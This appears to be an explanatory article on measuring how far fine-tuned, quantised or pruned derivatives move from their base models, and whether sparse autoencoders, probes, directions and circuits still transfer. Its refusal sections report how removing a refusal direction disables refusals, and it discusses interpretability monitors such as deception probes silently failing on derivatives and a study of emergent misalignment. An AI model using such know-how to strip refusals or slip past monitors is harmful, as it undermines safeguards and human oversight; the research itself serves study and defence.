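# Measuring mechanistic distance between a foundation model and its derivatives

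## What it means for understanding of a base model to carry over

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to particular uses. The adapted version is a derivative, and the model it was made from is its base model, whether or not the developer had already trained that model to follow instructions. Mechanistic distance measures how far a derivative's inner workings have moved from those of its base model.

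Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a model does from its internal computation. Researchers have done much of this work on a few foundation models, but most systems in use are modified versions of such models, and explanations of the original may not hold for them. Checking whether they do takes work for every derivative. Researchers hope that a single number, the mechanistic distance between a derivative and its foundation model, could show where that work is needed.

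### Weights and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the text. The weights form large matrices, which are grouped into layers that run one after another.

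For each token, a list of numbers called the residual stream passes through all the layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back, so after layer 20 the list is the sum of the token's initial code and the outputs of the first 20 layers. The list's values for one token at one layer are called an activation. (The word also covers other intermediate results, such as the output of a single component inside a layer.) Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), has 36 layers, and each of its residual-stream activations consists of 4,096 numbers.

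Developers modify a model's weights, but interpretability tools mostly work on its activations. The effect of a small weight change can pass through dozens of layers before it reaches the activations a tool reads, and the size of the change alone isn't enough to predict how those activations will differ.

### How developers make derivatives

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and trains them further, quantises them or merges them. Sharing an architecture or some code does not count.

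In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects prompts with the desired answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models with their starting points and found that SFT had left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, while RL had left between 36% and 92% unchanged. Only three of the fifteen comparisons were SFT.

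Part of that contrast comes from how computers store the weights. Most of these models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding erases any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. For example, a weight of 0.5 keeps its stored value unless training changes it by about 0.002. RL typically takes very small steps, and when Zhu and colleagues raised the step size, most of the weights that had seemed untouched did change.

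Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources needed for either kind of training. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The product can alter every entry of $W$, but only along 16 independent directions. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that full RL changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, yet in the four models whose updates were analysed for rank, the changes spanned more than 99% of the available directions. The adapter therefore looks like the larger modification by number of changed weights but the smaller by number of directions.

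Other modifications need no training. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which slightly changes nearly all the weights. Pruning sets weights that seem unimportant to zero or removes whole components. When components are removed, some of the base model's activations have no counterpart in the derivative. Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. A merged model has more than one parent, so someone must first decide which model to measure its distance from.

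Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantisations, but all the later generations descended from two fine-tunes.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect fine-tuning to make changes of limited scope because it typically takes far less computation than the original training. This is reasonable for most models on Hugging Face, but not for some commercial systems. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot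 AI, first by continuing its pretraining on a data mix dominated by code and then by RL. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. The company confirmed the model's origin only after users had spotted references to Kimi. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in the US notes that companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. If researchers cannot identify the base model as a result, they cannot measure the derivative's distance from it.

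### What there is to carry over

Understanding of a base model consists of findings about its internals and the tools researchers have built on those findings. A *feature* is something the model represents about its input, such as "this text is in Chinese". Features are hard to see directly because a model appears to represent far more of them than there are numbers in an activation, so features share numbers and a single number rarely means anything alone. This sharing can work because only a few features matter for any one token.

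A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this sharing. Its first half computes a score for each entry, or latent, in a large dictionary. It then sets all but the highest scores to zero. Its second half multiplies each surviving score by that latent's own direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation, and adds up the results:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $f_j$ the score of latent $j$, $d_j$ its direction, and $b$ a fixed offset. Training adjusts both halves until the sum comes close to the original activation across a large body of text. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's set of SAEs for its own models, the dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 64,000 latents per layer and uses 50 or 100 of them for each activation. Training does not assign meanings to the latents, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts on which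 it scores highest.

The Qwen team used one such latent to stop a Qwen3 model from drifting into Chinese halfway through its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by score and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it during generation, the answer stayed in English.

Each of these SAEs fits one layer of one model. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope have not been instruction-tuned. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the instruction-tuned versions are closer to what people deploy, and presents new SAEs for them. Reusing the old SAEs would have taken less effort, if they still worked on the instruction-tuned versions.

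A *direction* needs no dictionary. To find one for refusal, researchers collect activations on prompts that the model should decline and on harmless prompts, average each group, and subtract:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{decline}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding a multiple of $r$ to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing the component along $r$ makes it less likely to. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses this method, though, as its title suggests, any one such direction may be only part of the mechanism.

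A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. For example, one can record a model's activation $h$ for each of many true and false statements, then fit a list of numbers $w$ and an offset $c$ so that $w \cdot h + c$ is positive for the true ones. The probe breaks only mildly if a modification to the model shifts all activations by the same amount, because true statements still score higher than false ones and a new offset repairs it. The break is more severe if the modified model represents truth along a different direction, because changing the offset then can't repair the probe.

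A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a task. A well-known one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. For this finding to carry over to a derivative, the same heads would have to do the same jobs in the derivative. A correct answer from the derivative is weak evidence that they do, because other heads might have produced it.

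### Why a distance, and what it could answer

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen alone in 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, and Constellation Research quotes the same Hugging Face report as saying that 180 to 210 more appeared each day. Spending an hour on each new one would occupy about 25 people full time. Most don't warrant that much attention, so people want a quick way to pick out those that do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project on this problem, proposed comparing activations as a first screen, but called the idea an unproven heuristic.

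People tend to mix up three questions about a derivative model: how much it changed from the base model, what changed in it, and whether a given finding about the base model still holds. A distance measures how much the model changed. Model diffing looks for what changed by comparing the internals of the two models and trying to name the differences. A finding transfers if the feature, direction, circuit or probe does the same job in the derivative without refitting, and only a test of that particular finding can show whether it does.

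Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour drastically and still leave an older interpretability tool working well enough to help explain the change. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To see what had changed, the team applied an SAE with 2.1 million latents that they had trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, before any of this fine-tuning. One latent, which they labelled "toxic persona", had become more active, and suppressing it in the altered models reduced the malicious answers.

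A derivative can also behave exactly like the base model while tools built for the base model fail on it. If two successive weight matrices have no other operation between them, we can rotate the output of the first and build the opposite rotation into the second without changing the model's outputs. A probe fitted to the original activations between the two matrices will then give meaningless results, because those activations have been rotated. Ordinary fine-tuning does not produce clean rotations, but the example shows that identical behavior does not guarantee that the same tools will work.

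Researchers have four main candidates for the distance:

- Relative weight change is the size of the difference between the two models' weights, divided by the size of the base model's weights.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores from 0 to 1 how similarly the two models arrange the same inputs in activation space.
- KL divergence measures how much the derivative's next-token probabilities differ from the base model's on the same text.
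- The share of common latents comes from a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once, and is the fraction of its dictionary that both models use.

### What a cut-off would have to do

A cut-off is a value of one of these measures beyond which researchers don't rely on their understanding of the base model without new tests. Applying it has to take little work, because anyone who already has an SAE or a probe for the base model can run it on the derivative and see how badly it does. A cut-off that takes more work to apply than this direct check is of little use, unless it also covers findings for which no quick check exists.

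A distance measure also has to mean the same thing for different kinds of modification, and the weight measurements show how hard that is. *ISO* (2026) compared an SFT model and an RL model made from the same base, Qwen2.5-14B, and measured how much each had changed how strongly the weight matrices stretch their inputs. In the SFT model, that part of the change was two to three orders of magnitude larger than it would be if the change were spread evenly, while in the RL model it was about what an even spread would give. Two derivatives could therefore be equally far from their base by total weight change but have changed in quite different ways. Even a count of unchanged weights depends on when two weights are treated as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues treated them as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that the gaps between storable numbers grow with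 the size of the weight, so a fixed tolerance misses real changes in small weights. They scaled the tolerance to the weight and reported lower shares of unchanged weights on recent models.

The hardest requirement is that the measure should rarely indicate that transfer has succeeded when it has failed. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination, but a missed failure leaves someone relying on, say, a deception probe that no longer detects anything. A high success rate among cleared models can hide these misses. Suppose that a monitoring tool fails on 100 of 1,000 derivatives, and that a cut-off on the measure clears 800 derivatives, including 40 of those failures. The tool works on 95% of the cleared models, but the cut-off has missed 40% of the failures. The measure should therefore be judged by the share of failures it misses, calculated from derivatives on which someone has actually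 tested the tool.

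## Testing whether sparse autoencoders from the base model still work

Anyone who has a derivative's weights and an SAE for its base model can test directly whether the SAE still works on the derivative. Many people need this test because the public SAEs are often for a different version of the model than the one they want to study. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), which examines how multilingual models represent negation, found SAEs only for the base versions of its Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. It justified this on the grounds that the SAEs' makers had reported good reconstruction on instruction-tuned models and that steering the models through the latents had the expected effects.

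### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Run the derivative on a sample of text, often 50,000 tokens or more, and record the activation $h$ for each token at the layer the SAE fits.
2. Pass each activation through the base model's SAE, which returns a reconstruction $\hat{h}$.
3. Run the derivative again, but put $\hat{h}$ in place of $h$ at that layer and let the remaining layers continue from there.
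4. Compare the derivative's predictions with and without the replacement, and compare $\hat{h}$ with $h$.

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, even on the model it was trained on, so its results on the derivative should be compared with a baseline. One baseline is the same SAE's performance on the base model. A better one, where it exists, is the performance of an SAE trained on the derivative.

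The first measurement is the added prediction loss. A model's prediction loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The added loss is the increase that the replacement causes:

$$\Delta L = L(\hat{h}) - L(h)$$

A loss of 1.70, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of 18.3% for the correct token. Adding 0.10 to the loss lowers that probability to 16.5%.

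Some papers report the recovered loss instead. *Aligned Training* (2026) defines it in a form equivalent to

$$\frac{L_0 - L(\hat{h})}{L_0 - L(h)}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Zeroing a whole layer of the residual stream ruins a model, so $L_0$ is very high and even a mediocre SAE scores well. On Mistral-7B, an open-weight model by the French company Mistral, two SAEs with added losses of 0.12 and 0.28 recovered 98.7% and 96.8% of the loss. The second did more than twice as much damage, which is easy to miss in the percentages.

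Explained variance measures the reconstruction itself:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0, and an SAE that does worse than that scores below 0. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out $\mu$, which gives a higher score whenever the average activation is not zero. Other papers report the unexplained fraction, which is 1 minus the explained variance.

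The last measurement is the number of active latents per token, called L0. If many more of an SAE's latents are active on the derivative than on the base model, its dictionary probably fits the derivative less well. The count is uninformative for SAEs that always keep a fixed number of latents active, such as those in Qwen-Scope.

### Early results on chat models

In 2024, researchers ran this test on three base models and their chat versions. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of each of the six models, using text from the Pile, a public collection. The table gives the results on the chat models.

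| Chat model | SAE trained on | Added loss | Explained variance | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | base model | 0.10 | 60.9% | 126 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | chat model | 0.08 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | base model | 0.24 | 59.2% | 18 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | chat model | 0.43 | 76.1% | 27 |
| Gemma v1 2B Instruct | base model | 6.99 | −1,499% | 219 |
| Gemma v1 2B Instruct | chat model | 0.06 | 79.1% | 60 |

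On Mistral, the base model's SAE did nearly as well as the chat model's own. On Qwen, the base model's SAE explained much less of the variance than the chat model's SAE but raised the prediction loss by less. This can happen because some parts of an activation affect the later layers more than other parts do, so an SAE can miss much of the variance and still preserve what the model uses to predict the next token.

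Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, an early open-weight model by Google. The squared error of the reconstructions was about 16 times the variance of the activations. Replacing the activations with the reconstructions raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12, compared with 12.45 when the activations were set to zero. The researchers attributed the failure to instruction tuning, which had changed this model's weights unusually far compared with other fine-tuned models. This explanation is one of the main reasons to hope that a distance between models could predict transfer, but it was proposed after the fact and for a single failure.

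The table excludes activations with unusually large norms. These made up less than 1% of activations and mostly belonged to line breaks or the special token that starts a text. Each SAE in a pair reconstructed them badly on the model it wasn't trained on, and the errors spread to the predictions for other tokens. When these activations were included, the variance explained by the base model's SAE fell from 60.9% to 32.2% on the Mistral chat model and from 59.2% to −160% on the Qwen chat model. The added loss on Mistral rose only from 0.10 to 0.14.

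Leaving out extreme activations is defensible, since a few can dominate an average. *Qwen-Scope* filtered them out when training its SAEs, and reports that they are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. But a test that excludes them can only show that the SAE works on the remaining tokens, so anyone reporting such a test should give results with and without them.

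The choice of text mattered more than the choice of SAE. When the researchers replaced the Pile with Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, the base model's SAE added 0.33 to the loss and the chat model's SAE added 0.30. The gap between the two was still small, but both added far more loss than on the Pile. The chat model's loss on its own answers is only 0.16 without an SAE, so either SAE roughly tripled it. These answers are closer than the Pile to what users of a chat model see.

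### Two more fine-tunes

Later in 2024, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extended the test from general chat models to specialised ones. It applied existing SAEs for Mistral-7B to MetaMath, a version of Mistral trained on mathematics problems, and existing SAEs for Gemma v1 2B to a version of Gemma trained on Python code. Before the test, it measured how similar the activations were using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

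| | Mistral to MetaMath | Gemma to Python version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity of activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Added loss, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Added loss, derivative | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Explained variance, derivative | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Active latents, base model | 83 | 54 |
| Active latents, derivative | 90 | 85 |

The SAE transferred to MetaMath with slightly worse reconstruction and almost no extra damage to the predictions. On the Python version of Gemma, its reconstructions were useless. In both cases, the similarity of the activations correctly indicated whether the SAE would transfer, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

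The Python training also may not have caused the failure. The Python model was built from the instruction-tuned Gemma, while the SAE came from the original base model, so two rounds of training separated the SAE from the model it was applied to. The earlier experiments had already shown an SAE failing after the first round. Isolating the effect of the Python training would require an SAE for the instruction-tuned Gemma, or at least a measurement on that model with the same SAE. The same problem will arise for many models on Hugging Face, where a derivative's immediate parent is often itself a derivative and the only public SAE belongs to an earlier ancestor.

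The Gemma result also suggests that a sharp drop in the share of dead latents is a warning sign. On the original base model, 48.1% of the SAE's latents were dead, meaning they never fired on the 256,000 tokens of the test. On the Python version, only 0.1% were dead. Thousands of latents that had not fired on the base model now fired, though the ones the project sampled did so weakly. On Mistral, the share of dead latents barely changed, from 0.76% to 0.64%. A sharp drop shows that the activations have moved into regions the SAE was not built for, and one can check for it without training a second SAE.

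### Separating the text from the model

Both sets of experiments mainly used text similar to the SAEs' training data. This makes the comparison between models cleaner, but people use a mathematics model for mathematics and a chat model for conversation. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained SAEs on an early, a middle and a late layer of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They then measured the variance the SAEs left unexplained in three conditions: the base model on ordinary web text, the base model on real chatbot conversations, and the chat model on the same conversations.

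Switching the text while still using the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the derivative added another 2% to 3%. The change of text therefore caused most of the 7% to 8% degradation. The reused SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models and on conversations. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no degradation of either kind, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

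The test therefore has to run the base model and the derivative on the same text. Otherwise, fine-tuning will appear to have broken an SAE that always handled conversations badly.

How well a base model's SAE transfers can depend on the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues tested SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several rounds instead of adding one token at a time. They inserted SAEs from the base and instruction-tuned versions into the instruction-tuned model at six layers. The two SAEs gave nearly indistinguishable results at the five shallower layers. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base model's SAE damaged the predictions much more, especially on the model's own answers to instructions. The 2024 experiments on chat models used only middle layers, where transfer may be easiest.

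### The cost of refitting an SAE

An SAE that fails the test may still be a good starting point for a new one. The group that ran the early chat-model tests continued training the Mistral base model's SAE on the chat model's activations, using 5 million tokens instead of the 800 million needed to train one from scratch. The results below include the activations with unusually large norms.

| SAE on Mistral-7B Instruct | Added loss | Explained variance | Active latents |
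|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's SAE, unchanged | 0.14 | 32.2% | 170 |
| Base model's SAE, refitted | 0.11 | 65.4% | 86 |
| Chat model's own SAE | 0.08 | 69.4% | 101 |

Refitting gave the SAE most of the quality of a new one with less than 1% of the training tokens. On Qwen1.5-0.5B, 2.5 million tokens raised the explained variance from −160% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for the chat model's own SAE. The group did not try refitting on Gemma, so this reduction in tokens applies to derivatives on which the old SAE already nearly worked. It is not known how many tokens a badly broken SAE would need.

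Refitting might also reduce the work of labelling latents. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, changing only the random starting values. Fewer than 4% of the latents in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other. Anyone who trains a new SAE for a derivative can therefore expect to label nearly all its latents again. A refitted SAE starts from the old dictionary, so more of the labels might survive, but the 2024 experiments did not check whether its latents were still interpretable.

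Even a well-refitted SAE can't make up for weaknesses in the derivative. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, refitted Google's public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B to a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise AI-written text, then built a classifier on the latents. On text like the training data, the classifier was nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned model. On text from other sources, it mostly did worse than a classifier built on the original Gemma and the unchanged SAEs, because the fine-tuned model also did poorly on such text.

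A developer who expects others to reuse the base model's SAE can also fine-tune the model so that the SAE keeps working. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by discouraging activation changes that the SAE cannot express. The SAE still reconstructs the activations well after this fine-tuning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning replaces many of the features it had found. The method only helps with derivatives whose developers choose to fine-tune this way.

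### Good reconstruction with different latents

The measurements so far are averages over all latents, but an interpretability researcher usually cares about particular ones, such as a latent for Chinese text, and wants to know whether they still mean the same thing. To test this, the follow-up project on MetaMath and Gemma correlated each latent's scores on the same tokens in the base model and its derivative, using a sample of about 1,000 latents that were neither dead nor unusually active. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and MetaMath, so those latents fired in much the same places in both models. For Gemma and its Python version it was 0.39. About a tenth of the Gemma latents still had a correlation above 0.8, so some latents may keep their meaning even when the SAE as a whole has failed, although according to the project this could be noise.

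Galichin and colleagues found the opposite combination: reconstruction that held up while the latents changed. The usual explanation for why SAEs transfer is that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. To test it, the team ran the base and chat models on identical web text and picked out the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Between 13% and 17% of tokens met this condition, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens they compared the set of latents active in the base model with the set active in the chat model:

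$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of latents active in both}}{\text{number of latents active in at least one}}$$

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. These SAEs have 100 active latents per activation, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. The team uses the term *feature drift* to mean that fine-tuning mostly preserves the model's concepts but changes when the model uses them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) likewise found that fine-tuning changed the latents' scores far more than the underlying activations.

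It is unclear how much of this turnover is real drift, because a low overlap could also mean that the SAE describes the chat model's activations poorly and that which latents activate is somewhat arbitrary. Galichin and colleagues dismiss this explanation because reconstruction degraded by only 7% to 9%. But that figure is an average over all tokens, and they measured the overlap only on the tokens whose activations had changed most. On those tokens, the SAE's squared error was between 0.3 and 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models' activations. The SAE therefore captured part of what was new in the chat model, but its error was large enough that it may have missed some of the change.

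Their case study on refusal is more informative because it links the latents to behaviour. Chat models decline harmful requests, whereas base models generally don't. The team used a single SAE from the base version of Gemma-2-2B to list the 64 latents that responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. Only five latents were on both lists. The latents on the chat model's list accounted for much of its refusal behaviour, while those on the base model's list accounted for little of it. The mismatch may be partly due to the prompts, which were in conversation format only for the chat model. Still, someone who used the base model to find the latents for harmful requests and then monitored them in the chat model would mostly have been watching the wrong ones, and could not have told this from the reconstruction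 scores.

Drift also makes labels less reliable, because a latent that fires on different texts in the derivative may no longer fit its label from the base model. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a latent usually continues to represent a similar concept after fine-tuning. The two views are compatible if a latent keeps its meaning while the model applies it in new situations, but this has to be checked for each latent on the derivative's own activations.

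Pruned models show even more clearly that good reconstruction guarantees little. Borobia and colleagues applied a public SAE to Gemma 3 1B after setting half of the model's weights to zero with Wanda, a method that keeps weights that are large and receive strong inputs. The unexplained variance rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, and the number of active latents fell only from 11.4 to 11.0. The team concludes that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned this way, at least at moderate levels. But pruning also raised the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 64 to about 34,000. The SAE was therefore accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that could barely predict text.

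Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, offer better evidence for reuse after pruning because they tested more than reconstruction. They pruned half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with the same method and ran several tests on the original SAE, including whether separate latents represented separate concepts. The original SAE did only slightly worse than one trained on the pruned model.

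A low added loss is weak evidence that an SAE's latents correspond to anything the model represents, let alone to what their labels describe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed frozen at random values, and the frozen versions matched the ordinary ones on prediction loss. Explained variance distinguished them better, falling from 81% to between 27% and 43% with random directions.

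A more demanding test is to switch latents off in the derivative and see whether the expected behaviour changes. The "toxic persona" latent in the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o passed such a test. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* tested many latents at once, after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems. It applied the same SAE before and after the fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much they had changed. Switching off the most-changed latents quickly ruined the model's performance on mathematics, while switching off random latents did little harm. This ties the group to mathematics in the derivative, but confirming what any one latent does would take a separate test.

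## Testing whether directions, circuits and probes still do the same job

Testing a single direction, circuit or probe is simpler than testing a whole SAE. Researchers find it in the base model, apply it unchanged to the derivative, and measure whether it has the expected effect. A weak effect is ambiguous, because some models are harder to influence than others. Researchers therefore also search for the same thing in the derivative, using the same method and prompts, and compare the two effects:

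$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{E_{\text{base}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is how often the derivative shows some behaviour without intervention, $E_{\text{base}}$ is how often it does under the base model's direction, and $E_{\text{own}}$ is how often it does under its own direction. A share of 1 means the base model's direction works as well as the derivative's own, and a share of 0 means it has no effect.

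Some studies run the test in reverse, taking a direction from the derivative and applying it to the base model. If this works, the base model already responds to that direction, but someone who had studied only the base model might not have found it. Therefore, only transfer from base to derivative supports applying what was learned about the base model to the derivative.

### Facts, truthfulness and refusal

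In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several findings on the same derivatives. They mainly used the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, comparing each with its developer's instruction-tuned version and with a version other researchers trained by SFT alone.

The researchers first used activation patching to find where the models retrieve facts. The method uses pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model sees four labelled examples and must then judge a statement TRUE or FALSE. The researchers record its activations on the true statement, then run it on the false one, replacing a single activation (one token at one layer) with the recorded one. If this raises $\ln(P(\text{TRUE})/P(\text{FALSE}))$, the activation carried some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating this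 for every token and layer maps where the knowledge is located.

Across seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama and its two derivatives had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998. The Mistral correlations were similar except for one of −0.08, where the SFT model was so bad at the task that patching could not locate anything. These figures probably overstate the agreement a little, because the team rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and set the lower half of the range to zero, which gives any two maps many identical cells. Single cells still differed by up to 0.5, but the general locations of the facts stayed the same. Patching activations from the base model into a derivative nearly always worked, while patching in the other direction often failed. The derivatives could still use the old representations of facts but had developed new ones that the base models could not use.

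The direction for truthfulness transferred just as well. Du and colleagues computed it as the difference between average activations on true and false statements, then tested it as a probe on statements not used to compute it. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the derivative's own. They also steered the model by adding or subtracting the direction to flip its answers. On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the base model's direction scored within 0.04 of the derivative's own on every set of statements. The steering test is stronger evidence than the probe test because it shows that the direction still influences what the derivative does. But the statements were simple, on topics like cities, animals and Spanish words, so the result may not extend to a probe for deception.

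The results for refusal were different. The team built a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. As each model responded, they removed the direction on harmful prompts and added it on harmless ones. The table shows how often each derivative refused and the share transferred, calculated from those rates.

| Derivative | Intervention | None | Own direction | Base model's direction | Share transferred |
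|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | removed | 98% | 1% | 95% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | added | 0% | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | removed | 99% | 79% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | added | 1% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | removed | 98% | 0% | 87% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | added | 2% | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | removed | 85% | 4% | 13% | 89% |
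| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | added | 3% | 68% | 27% | 37% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction transfers only to a limited extent from a base model to its derivatives. This holds for the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, but on Qwen, removing the base model's direction worked nearly as well as removing Qwen's own. On the Llama SFT model, the base model's direction could cause refusals but not prevent them. Whether a direction transfers can therefore depend on the derivative and on how the direction is used.

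One likely reason for the failures is that base models have little refusal behaviour to study. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal directions from instruction-tuned models did work in base models. Facts showed the opposite pattern, transferring well from base to derivative and poorly in reverse.

A derivative's refusal direction also depends on how it was trained to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each: plain SFT, SFT on answers that include written reasoning, and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In all three models, the direction produced by training on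 written reasoning differed most from the other two.

### When the parts stay but their use changes

Du and colleagues also tested whether *entropy neurons* explain why post-training changes a model's confidence in its next token. These neurons sit in the last layer and have large weights, but hardly affect which token scores highest. Instead, they scale all the tokens' scores down together, which makes the model less certain. The team identified ten in each model. Base models and their derivatives had eight to ten of them in common, with very similar weights, so the team concluded that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence. But they compared only the neurons' output weights, and the same neurons could still change the derivative's confidence by firing more or less strongly.

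A direction can also gain an effect it lacked in the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops partway through a solution, often with the word "Wait", and tries something else. The derivative was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its larger model R1. The team ran the base model on the derivative's reasoning texts and computed a direction from the base model's activations shortly before each backtrack. Adding this direction to the derivative increased backtracking about as effectively as adding a direction computed from the derivative's own activations, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

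Tests on the base model alone would have suggested that the direction had nothing to do with backtracking. The study covers only one pair of models. The direction was also a poor probe for when backtracking would occur, so it is probably only part of the mechanism. Still, the study shows that a direction can persist in a derivative while its effect changes.

### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

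Researchers usually test a circuit by leaving its components running and replacing the outputs of all the other attention heads with their averages over many prompts. The circuit's *faithfulness* is the remaining accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

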